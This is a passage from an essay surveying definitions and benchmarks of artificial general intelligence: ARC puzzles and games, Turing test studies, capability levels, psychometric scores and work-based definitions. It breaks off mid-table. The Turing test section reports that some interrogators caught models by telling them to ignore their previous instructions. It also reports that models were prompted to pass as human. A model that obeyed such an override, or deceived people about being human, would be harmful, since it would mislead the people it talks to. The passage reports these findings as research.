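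The program NARS, for example, gives a belief such as "ravens are black" a frequency, which is the proportion of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which is w/(w + 1) for w pieces of evidence. After ten ravens, nine of them black, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. After a hundred ravens, ninety black, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.99. The confidence never reaches 1, because later evidence could always change the frequency. NARS also divides its time among competing tasks and reports the best answer it has found so far, so it may answer the same question differently on another day.

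Wang and Chollet would disagree about AIXI. Chollet's formula has no penalty for unlimited computation, but Wang's definition excludes AIXI because it never runs short of time or memory. Wang's definition also excludes ordinary sorting programs, because they have all the knowledge they need and do not adapt. Both these programs and NARS run on universal machines, so the difference between them lies in the program.

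Chollet and Wang also disagree about whether people should be the standard. Chollet ties his measure to tasks that matter to people, while Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wang for the objection that a human-centred definition leaves out every non-human kind of intelligence. However, Wang's broader definition also covers very simple organisms, which adapt with little knowledge and few resources. To distinguish them from people, the definition needs some way to describe degrees of intelligence, and it does not supply a score like Chollet's.

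### Grid puzzles

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which now has three versions. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In one task, a red shape in the first grid of each pair has moved in the second until it touches a blue shape. The test-taker must work out the rule, then use it on a new first grid to draw the matching second grid, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. Every cell must be correct, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

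The tasks require no language or schooling. They assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of apparently innate ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Every task has a different rule, and the organisers keep some tasks secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who attempted the original secret tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together they solved every task.

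ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but is harder for machines. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also holds competitions with strict limits on computing. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best entry that year scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a task. Commercial models could be run at greater cost, and the best scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a task (ARC Prize, 2025).

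A year later, both versions were nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched it on ARC-AGI-1 and were within about two points of it on ARC-AGI-2. Competition entries, which have to run offline, improved even more. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the secret ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent.

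### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people take when they first meet the game, and 100 per cent means matching or beating people on every level. People can solve all the games. This score is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers would be, because every action counts as experience. It also fits the criterion for AGI in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which is the ability to acquire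 any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Scores rose from near zero to 100 per cent in eight months, but they depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
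|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098 for the whole test, while the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. Standard runs cost more when the model was set to reason less, because it needed more actions to finish each game. The run at medium effort scored only 38.6 per cent and cost $48,090. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The model described each game's workings as logical rules and created its own shorthand for planning moves.

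OpenAI had objected to the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup without provider-specific settings to ensure fair comparisons. Both positions are reasonable, because the two setups measure different systems. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games, so the low standard scores partly reflect information the models lost between moves.

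Other developers added more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without changing the model, although they reran games that went badly and counted the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent with its own software. The people who designed the method deserve some of the credit for these results, and their contribution would count as priors in Chollet's formula.

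### Heavy search and targeted training

Developers may have raised their ARC scores in the way Chollet warned about. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the startup Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by adjusting the prompts and code around GPT-5.2, at just under $8 a task. Developers now also train systems on large numbers of artificially generated puzzles, although Chollet chose tasks he thought would be hard to generate this way.

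Chollet's main safeguard is to keep tasks secret, so that neither a system nor its developers can prepare answers to them. ARC Prize also plots scores against cost because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. A system that relies on heavy search therefore looks expensive beside one that does not.

These measures work well against memorised answers and wasteful search, but less well against practice, since somebody who has solved a million similar puzzles has an advantage on a secret one. The dollar cost of a run also leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. Leading language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Chollet wrote in his 2019 guidelines that nobody should use such a test for systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. By that rule, the models' scores cannot be compared fairly with people's.

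Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a much smaller model that started with no training and learned only from about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. This took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model has less than half the skill of GPT-6.2, but the proportional gap in experience is far larger, so it might be the more efficient learner. Under Chollet's rules, however, the two cannot be ranked directly, because efficiency can be compared only between systems that reach the same level of skill.

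The action counts in ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of efficient learning, since they measure how much experience of a new game a system needs. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can now learn these games in fewer actions than most people need. The results don't show how much the model's earlier learning contributed, though people also come to the games with years of experience.

### Puzzles and other tasks

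All three versions use coloured grids, and success on them may not carry over to medicine or managing a business. ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games isolate novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. That is plausible, but Chollet set a higher standard in 2019 when he wrote that a good test should come with statistical evidence that it predicts success at real tasks.

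GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, by the time OpenAI was puzzling over the model's low score on ARC-AGI-3. The score was at best a partial guide to the model's ability to handle novelty. Chollet could reply that the proof demonstrates skill and that ARC-AGI-3's games measure something else, but finding a new proof also requires a system to deal with something it has not seen before.

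According to R&D World, ARC Prize itself cautions that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic, whereas much of the world is open-ended. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Human priors

A test that assumes Core Knowledge favours people, who have it from birth, over systems that lack it. Chollet accepts this, but replies that every test assumes something, so designers should state their assumptions and choose ones that people and machines can share. The no-free-lunch theorem supports him, because no learner can generalise from examples without assumptions about the world. He thinks people learn quickly because of their innate assumptions, and recommends building similar ones into machines.

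He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every kind of intelligence on one scale. He argues that a measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that researchers can so far meaningfully assess only the range that matters to people. This is a good defence of ARC as a test of human-like intelligence, as he designed it, but a less persuasive reason to define intelligence in general by those tasks. An animal or machine that started with excellent assumptions about echoes and none about solid objects might learn quickly in a bat's surroundings and slowly in ARC's games. Its score would depend on which tasks the tester chose, much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the choice of reference machine.

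## General intelligence as matching human abilities

Chollet's tests use tasks that suit people, but his definition measures how efficiently a system learns. Under many other definitions, a system is an AGI if it can do what people can do, however it acquired its abilities. The standards in these definitions range from passing for a person in a short conversation to equaling the greatest scientists and artists.

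### The rules of the Turing test

Turing introduced his test with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with them from another room and has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and may claim to be the woman, while the woman tries to help. Turing then supposed that a machine took the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man played.

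In most recent versions of the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Researchers usually say that the machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance (50 per cent). Some organisers have instead used Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. They prefer to compare the results with those of the game between a man and a woman, as Turing proposed.

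### Results since 2025

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. Some language models received little more than background about the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak program.

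They later ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human.

| Program | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
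| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did when it was given the persona. When the models had no persona, undergraduates could reliably tell both GPT-4.5 and Llama from a person. Jones and Bergen think the result still holds, because every program needs instructions of some kind.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt, then had ChatGPT 5.2 try to convince 36 judges that it was human, with no time limit. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so small a sample, judges' true accuracy could be as high as about two-thirds.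 Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges, and they were right in only two of them.

Temtsin and colleagues obtained the opposite result. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games without a time limit. When a man imitated a woman, they were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the model fell far short of Turing's standard. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to say language models have passed, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. However, the length of a game did not predict accuracy in their data, and newer models did well in the fifteen-minute games and the untimed Finnish ones. Likelier explanations for GPT-4-Turbo's poor result are its age and its prompt, which told it to use formal language while making frequent grammatical mistakes.

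### Why passing settles little

These results support Turing's claim that a digital computer with the right program could do well in the imitation game, at least in conversations of this length. The same computers could run ELIZA, which usually loses, so the difference in performance comes from the program rather than the computers' universality.

It is much less clear that the winning programs are intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Ignorance was a fairly reliable sign of a human, so a model's answers have to leave out much of its knowledge if it is to pass. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human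 because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which makes it a test of human-likeness more than of intelligence. They still count it as some evidence of intelligence because, they argue, a model has to seem more human than half the real people it faces and cannot do that by superficial tricks alone. Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat the test as measuring whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

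A machine with human-level abilities could fail the Turing test because it was unwilling or unable to pretend to be human. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models". A machine could also pass without human-level abilities outside conversation. In principle, even a large enough lookup table could pass a test of fixed length.

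### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by what they can do, whether or not they seem human. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, uses two axes, generality and performance. Generality separates narrow systems, built for particular tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels.

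| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Deep Blue played chess extremely well, but its ability was narrow. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI in 2023. An unprogrammed universal machine would be at the lowest level of their scale, because it performs no tasks.

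Morris told Scientific American that there are important scientific questions about how language models produce their results and whether they replicate anything human-like. By design, the levels do not depend on the answers. A system that worked like Searle's Chinese room could therefore reach any level if it performed well enough on enough tasks.

Even the competent level is demanding, because it compares systems with skilled adults. To be competent at translating Finnish, a system has to match the median person who can translate Finnish, not the median adult. Among people who had learned ten unrelated skills, only about one in a thousand would be at or above the median in all ten. Real skills are related, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But most people never learn most skills, so a system that was competent across a wide enough range would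 be competent at more skills than any individual.

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to measure human performance on them, so two people could apply the levels to the same system and rate it differently.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies a list of tasks and defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The standard is one such adult, not the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated adults. The definition leaves out physical skills and, unlike definitions that refer to paid work, specialised know-how with economic value.

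The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of mental testing. They give many tests to many people and use factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, the tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

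Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. They count a system as an AGI if it scores 100 per cent.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
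| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what yesterday's conversation was about | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
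| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each score combines several smaller ones. The retrieval score, for example, includes up to 6 points for fluency and up to 4 for avoiding invented facts. One of the questions is about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. Both models earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

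The definition lets anyone assess a system by hand with the best tests available, rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also lets graders disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026, so the published scores are well out of date. For example, on-the-spot reasoning includes puzzles like those in Chollet's ARC, and newer models have nearly solved its first two versions.

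*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to store new memories. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. They also concede that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 28 per cent and every other ability for 8, GPT-5 would score about 46 per cent instead of 57.

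The weights matter less here than in Legg and Hutter's measure, which also depends on how its tasks are weighted. With any positive weights, a system scores 100 per cent only if it has full marks in every ability, so the choice of weights affects how close a system seems to be to AGI but not whether it qualifies.

A system would not need to be Turing-equivalent to qualify, because the tasks involve limited amounts of material, such as a short list or a film. A Turing-equivalent system running a program that eventually gave every right answer could still fall short, because speed accounts for a tenth of the score and Turing-equivalence does not depend on how long a computation takes.

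### Whether human abilities are the right categories for machines

Factor analysis describes how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy person. A short test can indicate a broad ability in people because the skills involved usually go together. A machine with a good score may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point to Scientific American about the bar exam and other standardised tests.

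There is some evidence that abilities are correlated in machines too. Two 2024 studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. This might indicate a general factor like the one in people, or only that models with more training are better at most things. It does not show that their abilities divide into the same ten groups as human abilities.

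The choice of ten also involved some judgment. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The definition omits six of them, including smell and touch. It also counts long-term storage and retrieval separately, while McGrew's list treats them as one ability, and this doubles their combined weight.

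*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends the basic structure because psychologists established it before the dispute about AGI began, so nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing a system fail at it. The paper also cautions that adapting the tests to machines, weighting them and certifying the results are new choices, which researchers should disclose. This assessment seems fair. The ten abilities are a reasonable checklist of what people can do, even if they are a poor account of how machines are organised.

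Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system has the abilities that underlie human performance, as well as whether it gets the same results. They call strengths that hide weaknesses "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that remembers facts unreliably can search for them. Morris and colleagues base their levels only on performance, so they would presumably accept these methods if they worked. The objection to these methods is partly practical, because rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks with weeks of accumulated material. A later system that overcame those problems would still have a memory unlike a person's, which would be a reason to deny that it was human-like but not that it was human-level.

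### Minimal AGI and the search for failures

Legg's 2007 definition with Hutter covered every computable environment, but he now also uses a scale that measures AI against people. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the lowest level, minimal AGI, as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

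Legg's minimal AGI has to match only a typical person, a lower standard than the well-educated adult in Hendrycks's definition, but his test for it is strict. The system must first pass a broad set of tests of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a task it fails. If they find none, it is a minimal AGI.

The search is valuable because a fixed set of tests can easily miss a rare weakness. If a system fails at one typical task in a thousand, a thousand randomly chosen tasks have a 37 per cent chance of revealing no failure, and five thousand have a chance below 1 per cent. People who can inspect the system should do better than random sampling, although they can never prove that no weakness remains. They should count a failure only if most people would have succeeded at the task, because anyone who studied a person for months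 would also find plenty of mistakes.

Testing a model only once on each task can also hide unreliable performance. Suppose two models each score 97 per cent on a set of easy questions when asked each question once. One always fails the same 3 per cent, so it would still score 97 per cent if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. The other has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question on each try, so it would score only about 86 per cent by that standard.

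The searchers should therefore repeat tasks and vary the wording. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions for another reason: developers sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests. People also make careless mistakes, so a system should only have to be as consistent as a person.

In the interview that The Decoder reported, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, provisionally 65 per cent.

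### Full AGI and the 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term AGI for something close to Legg's full AGI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. No individual has all of these capabilities, so Hassabis is comparing a system with the best that humanity as a whole has achieved, rather than with one well-educated adult as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

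In January 2026, Hassabis thought existing systems were "nowhere near" this standard. He said they still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continually, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. He also distinguished solving a problem from posing one. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture would not be enough, for example, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture. By October, he expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported.

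Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and completed the general theory in 1915, so nearly all the necessary physics was available. Modern models can explain general relativity because their training data contains many explanations of it, but this system would have to produce the idea itself, which is close to what Deutsch means by creating an explanation.

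Success would be remarkable evidence of scientific creativity, provided that the training data contained no later physics. It would reveal little about other human cognitive abilities, such as understanding a joke or following a film. Failure would be harder to interpret. The system might fail for lack of data, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, though they undoubtedly had general intelligence. The test therefore suits Hassabis's standard much better than a definition that requires only ordinary human abilities.

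### The claim that AGI has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego reject such high standards. They argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models are already AGI. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they think general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual has either. They also do not require a mind that works like a person's, because the human brain is only one way to build a mind.

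Chen and colleagues recommend judging machines as we judge one another, by accumulating evidence. They divide it into three tiers:

- the Turing-test tier, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert tier, which includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- the superhuman tier, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

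In their view, leading models have reached the first two tiers, and demanding the third would be unfair because very few people reach it. They also deny that general intelligence requires "universality", by which they mean having every ability, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms, rather than being able to run any program.

They argue that inventing facts does not rule out general intelligence in language models, since people have false memories and biases too. They answer the objection that models lack bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice. They also argue that speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

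These replies show that a general intelligence can lack any one of these things, but not that it can lack all of them at once or be unable to form lasting memories. Hawking's example also answers only part of the criticism that models are cut off from the physical world. Hawking could predict the consequences of actions even when he could not move, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who also objects to treating human intelligence as general, told an audience at Davos that language models cannot predict them well enough to plan.

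A language model has proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and models have learned ARC's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need. These results make another objection hard to maintain, that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems.

The greater difficulty is that passing the expert tier does not establish that a model has ordinary human abilities. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's general ability because people who can do such mathematics can almost always remember yesterday's conversation and find their way through a simple maze. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but could do neither reliably. Newer models may have closed many of these gaps, but showing this requires direct tests of memory, perception and consistency rather than olympiad results. A model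 that still falls well below ordinary people in some of these areas could count as an AGI if the definition requires only a broad range of typical human abilities, but not if it requires all of them.

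## General intelligence as doing paid human work

Several definitions of AGI are based on the paid work a system could do, whether or not it has the mental abilities that people use to do that work. A system that forgets yesterday's conversation might still meet such a definition if it could produce work that people would pay for.

### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute quotes his suggestion that progress towards human-level AI could be measured by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do. Nilsson's slides for a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), give examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal, proofreader, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper,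 and marriage and family counsellor.

Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that anyone actually automate them, partly because many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Probably no one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. MIRI replied that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

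This reply assumes that one system learns all the jobs. Nilsson's wording also allows a separate program for each job, so 1,500 specialised programs could pass together. MIRI itself denied that a "Kludge AI", assembled from the best narrow programs, would have general intelligence, because it might be unable to transfer what it had learned to a new field. To measure generality in a single system, the employment test therefore also has to require that one system learn all the jobs.

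### OpenAI's charter and the expert surveys

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that only makes a human worker faster. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's standard, which a machine could meet by doing a job acceptably, but "most" means the system can still be unable to do some jobs.

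Whether a system can do most paid work depends on whether jobs are counted equally or weighted by pay. Suppose an economy has six jobs that pay $20,000 a year and four that pay $50,000, and a system can do only the first six. It can do 60 per cent of the jobs, but these account for only 37.5 per cent of the pay. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that weights jobs by pay. An AI agent would pass his "economic Turing test" for a job if an employer tried it out in that job and hired it without knowing that it was an AI. Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, though he calls the result "transformative AI" and not AGI.

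Weighting by money has a drawback, because automation changes prices. If machines learn to do jobs that earn 60 per cent of all wages, and the price of that work then falls by nine-tenths, those jobs will make up only about 13 per cent of spending on work. A system that once did most economically valuable work would no longer do so, despite losing no abilities. Fixing the list of jobs and their pay at a particular date would avoid this.

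Surveys of AI researchers use a more demanding standard. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they define high-level machine intelligence as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast for this milestone was 2047 in a 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the full automation of labour at 2116.

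The 69-year gap is strange, because a machine that could do every task more cheaply than people can would presumably be able to do every job. The gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same milestone differently can move estimates by ten to fifteen years. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends gave central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.

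### The case for using work

Jobs vary, so a long list of them covers much of what people can do. The people who judge the work also usually didn't build the machine. A client who pays for a set of accounts wants them to balance, and has no reason to care whether the accountant seemed human or made a good impression in conversation. People tend to discover poor work when they try to use it. By contrast, interrogators in recent Turing tests spent much of their time on small talk.

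The criterion is also practical, since a government that wants to know whether AI will displace workers can learn more from a machine's performance at jobs than from its score on grid puzzles. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by economically valuable work partly because task performance is measurable.

However, pay is an imperfect guide to how difficult or important work is. Raising one's own children, for example, takes many human abilities but is unpaid. Chollet's objection to measuring skill also applies here, because developers might train a system separately for each job without making it better at learning new ones. This would matter to an employer mainly when the job changed.

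### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced a direct measure of this kind, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators compare each result with a human professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent at launch scored 2.5 per cent.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. This is a very large improvement in thirteen months. It is harder to dismiss than a rise in exam results because each project was something a client wanted done. However, the model still did not complete most of the projects, let alone show that it could do most paid work.

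The index covers only work that can be done remotely and delivered as a finished product. It excludes the work of dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides, all on Nilsson's list, and much of what office workers do, such as finding clients, settling disagreements with colleagues and noticing that a task is no longer worth doing. Employees also have to be dependable. If an agent succeeded at 41.3 per cent of projects and its successes were independent, it would complete three in a row only about 7 per cent of the time. An employer could still profit from such an agent by checking its work and discarding the failures, but a person would then be doing part of the job.

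### Why universality plays no part

Nilsson began the 2008 lecture with the universal machine. One slide quotes Turing's remark that a single machine will suffice for many different jobs, because the "office work" of programming replaces the engineering of a new machine for each. This explains how one computer could work as both a proofreader and a paralegal, given a program for each job. Without a program, a universal machine could not do any of the work on Nilsson's list.

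A system can meet this definition without being Turing-universal, since a fixed list of jobs, like a fixed set of mental tests, involves only limited amounts of material. Some jobs also need more than computation, because even a perfectly programmed computer needs a body to carry shingles up a ladder.

Definitions of general intelligence based on employment don't specify how an intelligent system must work or whether it must be human-like. A client who buys a translation doesn't need to know whether the translator reasoned, searched through millions of possibilities, or followed rules like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

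### AGI in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a definition based on work was also binding under a contract. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and that OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner (OpenAI, 2019). The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one human, combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, instead repeats the charter's definition almost exactly.

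Neither definition included a way to tell when a system had met it. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI as saying that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's rights by deciding that a system fit a vague term.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. The companies had not disclosed its terms, but The Information described them in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*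 describes this as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

This test is more exact than the charter's, but the result depends on the company's business as well as on what its system can do. A competitor that sold an equally capable system at a lower price could keep OpenAI's system from qualifying. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it would mean for an AGI to "generate" a profit, since profit depends on a company's staff, customers and costs as well.

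Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models after AGI, and could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it pursued AGI with OpenAI's technology before a declaration. The following February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

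Two months later they changed the terms. The amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April either dropped the provisions that depended on AGI or replaced them with fixed dates.

| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
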